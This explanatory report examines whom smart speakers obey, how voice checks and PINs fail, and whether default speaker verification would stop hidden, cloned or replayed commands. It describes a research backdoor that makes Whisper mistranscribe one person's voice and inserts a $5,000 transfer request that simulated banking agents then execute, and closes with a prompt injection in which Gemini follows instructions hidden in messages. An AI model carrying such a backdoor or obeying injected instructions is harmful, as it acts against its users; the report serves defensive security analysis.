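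The evidence on ultrasound is also indirect. MetaAttack succeeded in about three-quarters of attempts in 2025, so if the devices it targeted had ultrasound detectors, those detectors were not very effective.

Outside researchers can't easily settle these questions. Ning and colleagues note that Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei all restrict access to the audio on their smart speakers. A researcher can play an attack and see whether the device obeys, but if it doesn't, the cause could be a security check, ordinary noise reduction or a failure to recognise the words.

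## Whom a smart speaker obeys, and what a stranger can make it do

Even if a smart speaker doesn't detect that a command is hidden, it could refuse to act because the wrong person gave it. Amazon, Google and Apple speakers make that check for only some actions. When a speaker hears an unknown voice, it does one of three things, depending on the request and the owner's settings:

- It obeys, as it would for anyone. Turning on a lamp usually works this way.
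- It obeys but doesn't personalise the result. For example, it plays music from a default account instead of the person's own playlist.
- It refuses until it recognises the voice, hears a PIN or gets approval from the owner's phone.

### Default settings

Of the 17 devices in Sugawara and colleagues' study of laser attacks, only the four phones and tablets authenticated the user's voice. The other 13 were smart speakers and other household devices. On those with Alexa or Google Assistant, voice recognition was off until the owner set it up. As of 2026, the makers' help pages describe a similar arrangement.

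| | Amazon Echo | Google speakers | Apple HomePod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for an enrolled voice | Voice ID | Voice Match | Recognize My Voice |
| Do people have to enrol? | No | No | No |
| What a recognised voice adds | Personal calendar, messages, reminders and music | Personal results from Gmail, Calendar and Photos; own music and video accounts | Own music, Find My and secure accessories; messages, calls and calendar if Personal Requests is on |
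| What an unknown voice gets | General requests, home controls and, by default, purchases | General requests, home controls and a resident's music and video services | Music, timers, alarms, weather, news and other general requests |
| Main option for keeping strangers out | "Only recognized voices" for purchases | Voice Match together with personal results | Voice recognition together with Personal Requests |

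Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* describe voice ID as something customers can create so that Alexa recognises them and personalises its answers. Most of the uses in Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* are conveniences, such as skipping news items the person has already heard. The exception is shopping, where the owner can use voice ID to stop other people from placing orders.

Alexa accepts purchases by voice by default, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. The owner can select "Only recognized voices", but this setting excludes some purchases, including Kindle books, Audible, Prime videos, Alexa skills and Amazon Pay transactions (*Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*). The owner can also set a four-digit code that buyers must say aloud (*Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*), or select "No one" to turn voice purchasing off (*Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing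 On or Off*).

If a customer chooses not to save any voice recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on the account and Alexa stops recognising individual speakers. Amazon also deletes a person's voice model if Alexa hasn't recognised them for 18 months.

People can play music, set timers or ask for the news on a HomePod without enrolling their voice, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. Personal Requests, the setting that gives Siri access to messages, calls, calendars and notes, works only after a person has set up voice recognition. When HomePod carries out one of these requests, that person gets a notification on their iPhone or iPad, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*. The notification may alert the owner to a stranger's command, but it doesn't prevent the command.

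### Personal results without an enrolled voice

Google speakers can answer questions using the owner's Gmail, Calendar and Photos if the owner turns on a setting called personal results. If the owner has also enrolled in Voice Match, the speaker treats voices it doesn't recognise as guests and withholds these results from them. Google warns that someone who sounds like the owner might still be able to see the calendar or send an email.

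If personal results are on and nobody has enrolled a voice, anyone can get those results. A visitor or a voice on the television could ask for the owner's appointments. An attacker does not need to imitate anyone, because the speaker has no enrolled voice to check against.

According to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, turning off Voice Match also turns off personal results, but the owner can turn them back on without it. This makes it harder to have personal results on and Voice Match off by accident. Some households have a practical reason to choose that combination, because a Google Account can have only one Voice Match profile, and a couple who share an account can't both enrol.

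Smart displays also expose personal information without a voice command. When personal results are on, upcoming calendar events appear on the screen, where anyone nearby can read or act on them. The owner can stop these events from appearing unprompted.

Before HomePod could tell voices apart, only one person in a home could turn on personal requests, and HomePod then gave that person's messages and appointments to anyone who asked (9to5Mac, 2019). Apple now avoids this by requiring voice recognition for personal requests.

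### Phones, earbuds and glasses

Phones usually have one owner, so their makers connect the wake word to that person's voice. On Android phones, "Hey Google" stops working if the owner turns off Voice Match for their account, according to Google. On a Google speaker, turning it off removes personal results, but other people can still use the device.

The phones that Sugawara and colleagues tested checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word. The researchers trained iPhones and Android phones to recognise a woman's voice, and the phones carried out a man's command after she said the wake word. An attacker would therefore need only a recording of the owner saying the wake word, which anyone nearby could make when the owner used the phone.

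The researchers didn't need a recording of the owner in their tests. They enrolled one woman's voice on four phones and tablets and tried the 18 English voices of an online speech synthesiser. Each device accepted at least one of them as hers. Because the researchers enrolled only one person, the result doesn't show how often a stock synthetic voice would match other owners.

On devices that normally belong to one person, Amazon also restricts Alexa by default in ways it doesn't on an Echo. If the owner's phone is locked, Alexa on Echo Buds or Amazon's smart glasses blocks some responses about the owner's account, shopping, contacts, location and smart home. A Fire tablet with a passcode also restricts some features, though the owner can remove that restriction on a trusted Wi-Fi network. These restrictions rely on the owner's lock screen, which an Echo doesn't have.

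### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Newer assistants can do more for anyone who speaks to them. Alexa+ can send text messages from a customer's own number if the phone is connected to an Echo by Bluetooth, and it can draft and send emails if the customer links an email account. Amazon's description of these features does not mention a voice check. There may still be one, but owners can't assume that a stranger's request would fail.

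Amazon is more explicit about Remember This, a feature that stores details people ask Alexa+ to remember. The company warns that anyone who uses the customer's Alexa devices may be able to access these notes. If a family stores an alarm code this way, guests may be able to get it.

Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. The feature could also help an attacker who uses garbled commands. Recognisers have become much harder to fool with a garbled wake word, but an attacker who played a command just after the owner's request would not need one. Google's Continued Conversation, which owners can turn on for Gemini for Home in the settings, gives attackers the same opportunity.

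As soon as someone switches a home to Gemini for Home, Google makes the assistant available to everyone in the household, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, and everyone in the home can use its features, according to *Get started with Gemini for Home features*. By default, the assistant filters sensitive topics out of its responses to guests, but this does not stop them from controlling the lights.

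Subscribers to Google's most expensive home plan can ask Gemini what their cameras have recorded. The household manager can limit these searches to recognised voices or allow them for guests and children too. Google's examples include "What happened in my home today?" and questions about deliveries, and a burglar who heard the answers might learn when the house is usually empty.

Alexa and Gemini also differ in how they treat a child they don't recognise. If Alexa fails to recognise an enrolled child, it doesn't apply the parental controls unless the parents have turned on Amazon Kids for the whole device. Gemini treats any unknown voice, including a child's, as a guest and filters its responses by default.

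### What a stranger can do

The table below lists common actions and the protection on each. Some answers depend on the maker, the accessory and the owner's settings.

| Action | Open to an unknown voice? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Control lights, plugs and thermostats | Yes | Usually none |
| Play music or video | Yes, often from a resident's account | People can link their own accounts, but guests may still use a resident's |
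| Make calls with an Echo | Yes, once a resident has set up calling | The owner can turn off communication on a device |
| Read a personal calendar or send a personal message | Varies | HomePod requires voice recognition; Google does if someone has enrolled |
| Buy something from Amazon | Yes, by default | Optional voice code, or a limit to recognised voices |
| Lock a door or arm an alarm | Often | Usually none, because these actions increase security |
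| Unlock a door | Usually not | PIN with Alexa or Google Assistant; approval on an iPhone or iPad with HomePod |
| Open a garage door | Sometimes | PIN if the owner or manufacturer has set one |
| Unlock a car through Alexa | No, unless the owner has opted out of the PIN | Voice ID with a PIN or one-time password, or a PIN managed by the carmaker |
| Search camera history with Gemini for Home | Depends on the household's setting | The manager can require a recognised voice |

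Esposito and colleagues attacked an Echo by playing commands in a synthetic voice through its own loudspeaker. The voice did not belong to anyone in the house, so the attack confirms the answers about lights, calls and purchases.

The risk from a smart plug that anyone can control by voice depends on what is plugged into it. A stranger who turns on a lamp causes little harm, but Apple's *Control your home with Siri* also gives "Turn on the heater" as an ordinary command. The assistant registers that it is switching on an accessory, but may not detect that someone has left clothes over a heater.

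Questions can be risky too. Apple suggests asking HomePod "Is the front door locked?" A stranger who heard the answer would learn whether the door was locked without changing anything the owner might notice. But an attacker outside a closed window would probably not hear the reply, and anyone inside might.

On Alexa, a stranger may also be able to remove some of the evidence. If the owner allows people to delete recordings by voice, anyone with access to the device can ask Alexa to delete recordings from the account, according to the British version of Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. A purchase would still appear in the order history.

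### Door locks and PINs

Makers were slower to let voice assistants unlock doors than to let them control lights. In 2016, Alexa could lock a door fitted with an August smart lock but not unlock it. August's chief executive, Jason Johnson, told Fortune (2016) that Siri was more secure because it was tied to an individual. Apple had not yet released its HomePod speaker, so people used Siri on an iPhone or Apple Watch.

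Amazon let Alexa users unlock doors by voice starting in 2018. The owner had to turn the feature on and say a four-digit PIN every time. According to Consumer Reports, turning it on meant re-entering the Amazon account's email address and password, and Alexa disabled the feature after three wrong PINs. Alexa did not check the person's voice, so anyone who knew the PIN could unlock the door, as VentureBeat pointed out.

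With a limit of three guesses, a stranger has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code that the owner chose at random. The chance is much higher if the owner chose something obvious. A stranger could also disable voice unlocking by deliberately making three wrong guesses, which would be a nuisance but would leave the door locked.

Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Assistant left PIN checks to the companies that made the locks and other accessories. They tested an August Smart Lock Pro connected to a Google Home. August accepted PINs of one to six digits and did not limit wrong guesses or make the user wait between them. A program with a synthetic voice tried one number after another.

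Each attempt took about 13 seconds, so the time needed to try every PIN depended on its length:

- One digit: 10 attempts, or about 2 minutes
- Three digits: 1,000 attempts, or 3.6 hours
- Four digits: 10,000 attempts, or 36 hours
- Six digits: 1,000,000 attempts, or about 150 days

An attacker would, on average, find a random PIN halfway through the list, so a four-digit PIN would take about 18 hours. The researchers tested three-digit and four-digit PINs, and the door unlocked when the program reached the correct number. The Google Home announced each wrong guess aloud, which would normally alert anyone at home, but an attacker could first tell it to lower the volume. The long attack would be most practical while the residents were away.

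An attacker may not have to guess the PIN, because anyone who hears the owner say it can repeat it later, and people often use the same number for several services. Sugawara and colleagues point out that requiring a PIN for more commands gives eavesdroppers more chances to hear it. The PIN still protects against an attacker who can send sounds into the house but has never heard the number.

The researchers also found ways around the PIN. August locks required a PIN to unlock the front door, and Ring alarms required one to disarm, but garage door openers often opened the door without one. If the garage leads into the house, the PIN on the front door adds little protection.

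When the researchers turned on voice recognition, Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from an unfamiliar voice but still accepted security-critical commands from it, such as unlocking a door. The researchers suspect that the speakers refused the purchases because they could not determine which account to charge. If so, the restriction was for billing, not a general security policy.

Cars had similar weaknesses. The researchers needed no PIN to locate a Tesla Model S, unlock its doors and trunk, and control its heating through an unofficial service connected to the car. They could not start it unless the key was nearby. Ford required a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine remotely but did not limit wrong guesses. The Ford's engine stopped when someone shifted out of "Park", so a thief could get into the car but not drive it away.

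An attacker could exploit all these weaknesses with any hidden command that the speaker recognises, not just one sent by laser.

### Changes since the laser study

The clearest improvement is in Amazon's requirements for connected cars. According to Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, which Amazon updated in July 2026, a skill that unlocks a car has to use one of two forms of protection:

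- The owner sets up a voice ID and confirms the request with an Alexa PIN or a one-time password.
- The carmaker manages a PIN of at least four digits. After three wrong attempts in a row, the owner has to reset it, and even the correct old PIN no longer works.

The second option would stop an attack that tries every number, but it does not require a recognised voice. Amazon also lets carmakers offer an opt-out after the owner has set up a PIN. These requirements apply to Alexa, but Sugawara and colleagues controlled the cars through Google Assistant, so the original attacks may still work.

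Spoken PINs are still common for door locks. eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa* describes one for both Alexa and Google Assistant. Homey, which makes smart home hubs, lets owners put a PIN on locks, alarms and garage doors controlled with Google Assistant. Its *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* explains that owners have to turn on this protection and choose which devices it covers. Garage doors can therefore now have the protection that many lacked in the laser study. It is unclear whether every lock that works with Google Assistant now limits wrong PIN guesses.

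Some companies avoid the problem by refusing the most dangerous commands. SimpliSafe, which makes home alarms, lets people arm the system and lock the door through Alexa or Google Assistant, but not unlock it, according to its *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate*. To unlock it, the owner has to use the app, a keypad or the lock itself.

Google has taken a similar approach in its Gemini mobile app. In 2025, a Google community specialist told a user in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* that Gemini would not open a garage door from a Pixel Watch because it blocks actions that could compromise home security. The specialist suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still allowed such actions. It is unclear whether Gemini for Home applies the same restriction on speakers.

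According to Apple's early HomePod guide, as reported in iDownloadBlog's *Unlocking HomeKit security accessories via Siri on HomePod requires iOS device authentication*, people had to use Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode on an Apple device before Siri would unlock a door. HomePod could not tell people apart at the time, so without this step a thief could have shouted the command through a window. Apple still says people must unlock their device before Siri will unlock a door. It now also lists control of secure accessories among the benefits of voice recognition on HomePod, but does not explain exactly how the two checks work together.

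The protection failed for at least one owner. In a MacRumors forum discussion from around spring 2025, StumpyBloke reported that any HomePod in the house would unlock the front door while the owner's phone was locked. The command also worked for a friend, whom Siri mistook for the owner. Another user who tried it had to continue on an iPhone or iPad. StumpyBloke was using test versions of Apple's software and suspected a bug, so this isolated case is weak evidence about released products. It does show that a fault in the assistant's software can remove a safeguard without any change to the lock.

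### Commands from televisions, children and a parrot

Outsiders have already controlled smart speakers with ordinary, audible commands. In April 2017, Burger King aired a 15-second television advertisement in the United States that included a question to Google's assistant about the Whopper, to extend the advertisement to viewers' own speakers. Google Home speakers near the televisions began reading out a description of the burger.

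*Everything You Need to Know About the Security of Voice-Activated Smart Speakers*, a 2017 guide from the security company Symantec, evidently describes the same case. Within hours, Google filtered the sound pattern so that it no longer triggered the devices. It could do this without updating each speaker because its own servers interpreted the commands.

Such a filter works well against a broadcast, since every speaker picks up the same recording and the company can easily get a copy. It is less useful against a command made for one house, which the company may never learn about. Its usefulness against a hidden command in a popular video would be somewhere in between, because many speakers might respond before anyone worked out what had triggered them.

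Symantec's guide mentions reports of children ordering toys without their parents' knowledge, and of a parrot in London that ordered goods. Alexa asked for confirmation before completing an order, but a child could say yes. A spoken code may not help for long either, because a child can overhear it.

Fortune (2017) advised Echo owners in January 2017 to turn off voice purchasing or require a four-digit code. Nine years later, Amazon still turns on voice purchasing by default. Owners can still turn it off or require a code, and they can also limit it to recognised voices.

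A speaker can also act on a conversation that nobody meant as a command. VentureBeat mentions a woman in Oregon whose Echo recorded a private conversation in 2018 and sent it to one of her contacts. There was no attacker, but the mistake had the same result as a successful eavesdropping attack.

### Hidden commands and crime

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a criminal using a hidden command against a smart speaker. The Burger King advertisement and the children's purchases used speech that people could understand. In its 2017 guide, Symantec reported that nearly all existing attacks on smart speakers misused official commands rather than altering the device's software. The company had not seen malware infect speakers on a large scale.

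Nicholas Carlini, who had helped develop several attacks using hidden voice commands, told the New York Times in 2018 that he assumed "malicious people already employ people to do what I do", Android Police reported.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a victim might never connect an unexpected action with a sound, especially an inaudible one. In Esposito and colleagues' experiments, people who noticed strange behaviour from an Echo usually blamed a fault. A suspicious owner could check the recordings and transcripts in their Alexa history, unless someone had deleted them.

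Criminals may also have little reason to use hidden commands. According to Symantec's guide, a burglar could just shout "open the front door" at a speaker connected to an unprotected lock. If the house is empty, disguising the command adds work without making it more likely to succeed. Hidden commands are more useful when someone is home and paying attention, but that is also when an unexpected reply or a moving door is most likely to give the attacker away.

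### Why the makers leave access open

Amazon, Google and Apple design smart speakers for shared spaces. Google says several people can share one of its speakers, and Apple allows guests to use Siri for music, timers and news. If a speaker ignored anyone whose voice was not enrolled, a babysitter or visiting grandparent could not turn on the hall light or stop a kitchen timer.

Google speakers and HomePods each support up to six enrolled voices. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* advises larger households to prioritise people who need specific controls, such as children or guests. Enrolling with Google requires a Google Account, and Apple does not offer voice recognition in every language or region. Amazon requires a parent's permission before it creates a voice ID for a child.

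A speaker that obeys any voice can help in an emergency. Amazon sells a service that lets anyone in the household say "Alexa, call for help" to reach a trained agent. A strict voice check might reject a frightened child or an injured person whose voice sounds different from usual.

The companies are also cautious about relying on voice recognition. Amazon's *Add Personalization to Your Alexa Skill* warns developers that "Personalization isn't authentication" and tells them not to depend on it when they have to know who someone is. In 2018, Amazon scientist Nikko Strom told an audience that voiceprints "are not safe enough for large, important transactions", GeekWire reported. He was more comfortable using them for shopping, where Amazon could message the customer and let them cancel an order.

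Stronger checks would take away some of the convenience that makes people choose voice control. VentureBeat noted that requiring a particular phone or a fingerprint would make unlocking a door safer but more cumbersome. Rob Martens of the lock maker Schlage told VentureBeat that the industry was moving from only keeping intruders out to also letting in people and services the owner wants, which involved trade-offs.

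Sugawara and colleagues describe the result as a security model based on proximity. The speaker treats anyone close enough to talk to it as a legitimate user, and the makers rely on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep attackers away. These barriers work reasonably well against a stranger on the pavement, but not against a television already in the room or a laser beam that passes through the glass.

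## Whether checking the voice by default would stop the attacks

Smart speakers check who is talking before some requests, depending on the maker and the owner's settings. Manufacturers could instead turn on speaker verification for everyone and apply it to every request. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. A hidden command does not carry the owner's voice.
2. Speaker verification rejects all other voices.
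3. An attacker cannot supply the owner's voice.
4. The cost to legitimate users is acceptable.

None of the four premises is true in general. If they all were, a speaker would ignore every hidden command, whether it arrived as hiss, music or ultrasound. Filters and detectors can't do that, because each works only on certain kinds of attack. A default voice check would mainly stop attackers who send the same sound to many homes, since one recording can't match thousands of different owners. It would do much less against someone who has picked a victim and recorded them speaking.

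### Commands that carry the owner's voice

An attacker who hides a synthetic voice in a song usually has no reason to make it sound like the device's owner, so many hidden commands probably don't match the owner's voice. But an attacker can also start from recordings of the owner's speech.

Garbling a recording doesn't necessarily remove the speaker's identity. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah's team found that two Microsoft services still recognised the original speaker. One service identifies which member of a group is speaking. To test it, the researchers enrolled 16 people and made ten garbled recordings of each of six of them. The other service checks whether someone saying a required phrase is a particular person. For that test, six volunteers recorded the phrase three times to enrol and once more for the attack.

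The attacker needs a recording of the victim. The researchers sent the garbled recordings as files, so the result doesn't show that the recordings would pass a check in a real room.

An attacker can also add a short sound to a request while the owner is speaking, as AdvPulse and SpecPatch do, so most of what the microphone picks up is the owner's voice. When Wang and colleagues tried this kind of attack on commercial systems, the recognisers still transcribed what the person had said.

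*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no added sound. The attacker gives the speech recogniser a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its output when a certain trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors used triggers such as birdsong or an ultrasonic tone, but this one responds to one person's natural voice, whatever that person says.

The attacker trains an existing recogniser in two phases. In the first, the recogniser learns to tell 251 speakers apart while it continues to practise transcription. The training minimises

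L = L_ASR + 0.3 L_spk

where L_ASR is the error in the transcript and L_spk is the error in naming the speaker. In the second phase, the attacker supplies recordings of the victim with false transcripts, mixed with recordings of other people with ordinary transcripts. Two minutes of the victim's real speech were enough when the researchers added 18 minutes of cloned speech.

The researchers first trained OpenAI's Whisper to replace everything the actor Judi Dench said with "I am hacked". It did so for 90 percent of new recordings of Dench and for 1.7 percent of recordings of other people. With four other actors as targets, the average success rate was between 50 and 68 percent. Added noise and echo lowered the rate for Dench only to between 81 and 84 percent, so the noise and echo in a real room would not necessarily protect the victim.

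In a more dangerous version, Whisper added a request to transfer $5,000 after the victim's words in 93 percent of the transcripts. The researchers then gave successful transcripts to four AI agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer 48 to 82 percent of the time. Multiplying the two success rates suggests that 45 to 77 percent of the victim's recordings would lead to a transfer. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for both stages.

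A voice check can't stop this attack, because the owner is the one speaking. It confirms who is talking but doesn't test whether the recogniser transcribes their words correctly.

The attacker needs access to the recogniser's training, for example as an employee or through a compromised supplier. Getting that access is much harder than playing a sound near a speaker. Krčo and colleagues did not test a smart speaker. They found that further training on clean recordings practically removed the backdoor from Whisper, leaving a success rate of at most 2.3 percent. This was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, where one set of clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from 46 to 32 percent.

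### Voices that the check should reject

Some evidence supports the second premise. FakeBob, a form of adversarial audio, alters one person's speech so that a verifier accepts it as someone else's. Wang and colleagues made ten recordings against each of two older verification models, and every recording fooled the model it was made for. When played through a loudspeaker, none fooled Google's assistant, Siri, Bixby or SpeechBrain, an open-source verifier. In those tests, however, the alterations were about as loud as the speech, and the assistants may not have accepted the real owner with that much noise.

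More seriously, a check may cover only the wake word, as it did on the phones in Sugawara and colleagues' laser study. An attacker can then play a recording of the owner saying the wake word and follow it with a command in any voice. Hernández Acosta, Reinhardt and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Wake Words* that smart speakers authenticate people mainly by checking the voice that says the wake word, although their study at the University of Göttingen doesn't test commercial speakers for this weakness.

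Engineers have a reason to concentrate on the wake word: if everyone says the same phrase, the system can compare how they say it without allowing for different words. Wang and colleagues found this kind of check harder to fool than SpeechBrain, which accepts any words. Checking the whole request therefore closes one gap but may be easier to fool with an imitation. A manufacturer could require both checks, but the assistant would then wrongly refuse more requests.

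Hernández Acosta and colleagues built a prototype that checks the whole request. A neural network turns a voice into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that describes it. The prototype then compares the embedding of a new request, a, with the one that the user enrolled, b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, 0) give 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. At the researchers' threshold of 0.85, the prototype would accept the first pair as the same person and reject the second.

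The researchers imitated a replayed wake word using recordings of many people reading the same English text. They treated the first three words as the wake word, joined one person's wake word to another's command and tested whether the prototype detected the change of speaker. For native English speakers, it accepted 0.43 percent of the attacks and refused 5.11 percent of legitimate requests.

Those recordings came from a laboratory, and each lasted about 24 seconds. The researchers also collected realistic commands of two to four seconds from 17 German speakers, and the prototype did much worse on these. Their published counts imply that it accepted about 12 percent of other people's commands and refused about 9 percent of the enrolled person's own. For one pair of participants, it accepted 57 of 60 commands from each person as the other's. Most mistakes were between people of the same gender.

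Amazon, Apple and Google may have better models than this small network, which the researchers trained on English audiobooks. But the difference between 0.43 and 12 percent shows that good results on long, clean recordings do little to predict results on a short command like "turn on the light".

A shared speaker also gives a stranger several chances to match someone. Suppose that the chance of wrongly matching one enrolled person is p, and that matches with different people are independent. The chance of matching at least one of four is

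1 − (1 − p)⁴

This is 1.7 percent if p is 0.43 percent, and 40 percent if p is 12 percent. The independence assumption holds only approximately, because someone who sounds like one member of a household may also sound like another.

### Recordings and cloned voices

The simplest way to supply the owner's voice is to record it. Hernández Acosta and colleagues acknowledge that checking the whole request doesn't prevent an attacker from replaying a recording of the whole request. A guest who has recorded the owner saying "Alexa, unlock the front door" could play it back later. People nearby would understand the command if it came from a loudspeaker, but an attacker could send the same recording by ultrasound or laser.

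An attacker who clones the victim's voice doesn't need a recording of the victim saying the command. Text-to-speech cloning uses a sample of the victim's voice to read any text aloud in that voice. Voice conversion makes another person's speech sound like the victim while keeping the words.

In 2023, voice cloning could not yet reliably get past the most resistant assistants. Wang and colleagues cloned ten volunteers' voices with two voice-conversion programs and two commercial services, then tried to wake locked phones with the clones. Every method fooled SpeechBrain, but clones made quickly from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby.

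The commercial services also offered a slower method that used more recordings of the victim. Even the best clones it produced failed in at least half of the attempts to get past Siri and Bixby. The attacker might need more than 20 recordings with specified content, which would be hard to collect without the victim's help. Wang and colleagues suspect that Siri and Bixby had learned how their owners say the wake word as well as the sound of their owners' voices.

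A voice check that stops cloned voices half the time is weak protection if the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 88 percent of the time. Retrying would help much less if the clones consistently worked for some victims and failed for others.

The phone results don't show how well an Echo is protected, because an Echo accepts most requests from any voice. An attacker could turn off a lamp, for example, without using a cloned voice.

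The SUAD attack, published in 2025, suggests that quick clones have become more effective. Liu and colleagues needed about five seconds of speech to clone a victim's voice, and the cloned commands usually woke the phones on the table. None of the quick clones in the 2023 test woke Siri or Bixby.

The comparison between SUAD and SurfingAttack is limited because their tests used different phones and cloning systems, and only five people supplied voices for SUAD. Liu and colleagues also corrected SUAD's commands for distortion in the tabletop, so its advantage over SurfingAttack doesn't show how much the cloning contributed.

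Cloning a voice is now easy. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) reports that open-source systems can produce convincing speech within minutes from a sample of 5 to 10 seconds. A voicemail greeting or an online video could supply that much. *From One Stolen Utterance*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, reports that criminals already use cloned voices to forge identities.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested how convincing current voice clones are. Three listeners heard pairs of clips with the same words, one real and one cloned, and picked the one they thought was real. With Qwen3-TTS, an openly available system, they picked the clone in 27 or 36 percent of rounds, depending on how the researchers supplied the voice sample. Guessing at random would give 50 percent. The other three systems each fooled the listeners in at most 9 percent of rounds.

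Baroudi and colleagues also ran the clips through a standard fake-speech detector trained on recordings from 2019. It flagged 13 percent of the clones made with one Qwen3-TTS method and 1 percent of those made with the other, but also 17 percent of the real recordings, so it couldn't tell these clones from real speech. It did catch 89 percent of the clones from an older system, XTTS-v2. A detector that works against one cloning system may therefore fail against another.

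These tests measured whether clones fool people and a detector, not whether they fool Siri or a smart speaker. The listeners noticed that clones tend to keep a steadier pace than real speakers. If Wang and colleagues are right that some assistants check speaking style, those assistants could use this difference to detect clones. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2026), Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues study another defence, which checks both whose voice it is and whether it is genuine. Most current systems of this kind pair a speaker verifier with a separate detector of fakes. Liveness detection could also help, since a clone is normally played through a loudspeaker.

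Voice cloning helps much less when an attacker puts a command in a popular video, because the attacker can't clone every viewer's voice. Suppose the command would work on 500 speakers without a voice check. If each speaker instead checked for one enrolled user and wrongly accepted 0.43 percent of other voices, about two would carry out the command. At 12 percent, about 60 would. Even a mediocre check would therefore block most of a mass attack, if it covered the action the attacker wanted.

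### The cost of refusing the owner

If the voice check wrongly refused 5 percent of requests, a household that makes 20 requests a day would have one refused each day, or 365 a year. Most households may never face a hidden command, so nearly every refusal would be a mistake, and people might turn the check off.

Hernández Acosta and colleagues' results show how much the number of refusals depends on the speaker and the surroundings. The table applies these results to the same 20 requests. The researchers added the noises to clean recordings and imitated a closed door by removing high frequencies.

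| Condition | Requests wrongly refused | Refusals in 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| French accent | 2% | 0.4 |
| Native English speaker | 5% | 1 |
| Barking dog | 8% | 1.6 |
| German accent | 9% | 1.8 |
| Traffic noise | 37% | 7.4 |
| Rain | 41% | 8.2 |
| Muffled speech | 68% | 13.6 |

The researchers point out that rejecting muffled speech also hinders an attacker behind a door. But it may reject an owner calling from the next room, which is a normal way to use a smart speaker.

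An owner can repeat a refused request. If two attempts were independent, a 5 percent rejection rate would mean that both failed only once in 400 requests. But they aren't independent, because noise from rain or traffic continues between attempts. Allowing more attempts also helps the attacker.

Among commercial assistants, Siri and Bixby resisted cloned voices best but were also the hardest to wake. Alexa was the easiest to wake, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a voice check on its wake word. Phone users can touch the screen if the assistant rejects their voice, but someone across the room from a smart speaker can't.

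Guests would fare worst, because a strict check refuses everyone who hasn't enrolled, and enrolling every visitor is impractical. The speaker could let unknown voices control ordinary devices, but a hidden command could then control them too. Children would have to enrol again from time to time, because their voices change as they grow up.

A default check would also require a stored voiceprint, such as an embedding, for every regular user. People can change a stolen PIN, but they can't easily change their voice. The recordings used to create a voiceprint may also reveal a person's emotional state or health.

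Hernández Acosta and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the voice profiles and recordings on the device. Their prototype doesn't store recordings of people it fails to recognise. Its voice check took about 0.2 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, while Alexa's online service took 1.1 to 1.8 seconds to respond. A manufacturer could therefore verify voices locally without adding much delay. The prototype still sent accepted requests to Amazon, so the audio of those requests did not stay private.

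### Protecting the action instead

A manufacturer could let anyone control the lamp but require an extra check before unlocking a door. The table compares ways of doing this. In a one-way attack, the attacker can play sounds but can't hear the speaker's reply, as with a command hidden in a video.

| Safeguard | Does it stop a one-way attack? | Does it stop someone with recordings of the owner? | Main drawback |
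|---|---|---|---|
| Voice check | Usually, if the attacker uses another voice | No, if the recordings contain the right words | Refuses owners by mistake |
| Spoken PIN | Yes, unless the attacker knows or guesses it | Not if a recording contains the PIN | Other people can overhear it |
| Spoken "yes" | No, because the attacker can add a "yes" after a pause | No | Easy to give without thinking |
| Random spoken challenge | Usually | Yes, unless the attacker can hear the challenge and answer it | Takes time at every use |
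| Approval on an unlocked phone | Yes | Yes | Requires a phone within reach |

A spoken PIN protects the action without a stored voiceprint, and a guest who knows the PIN can use it. It needs a limit on wrong guesses, which August's lock lacked in the laser study. Adding a voice check would stop an eavesdropper who only remembers the number, but not one who recorded the owner saying it.

In a random challenge, the smart speaker might ask the user to repeat two words chosen from a list of 100. There are 10,000 ordered pairs if words can repeat, so an answer prepared in advance would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If adversarial audio takes hours to compute, an attacker can't produce it in time to answer the challenge.

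An attacker who can hear the question, as in SurfingAttack, has a much better chance and could synthesise the two words on the spot. If the speaker also verified the voice, the attacker would need to clone an accepted voice, but with a sample of that voice, the attacker could make the clone say any words.

Approval on a phone is stronger because no sound played to a smart speaker can press a button on a locked phone. The phone has to require a touch, a face scan or a passcode, since a voice assistant on the phone could otherwise act on the same hidden commands. The screen also has to show what the owner is approving.

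A spoken "yes" can fail as a safeguard even when the real owner says it. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant through Android notifications. SafeBreach researcher Or Yair found that when victims asked Gemini to read out their notifications, it could follow instructions contained in a WhatsApp, Slack or SMS message.

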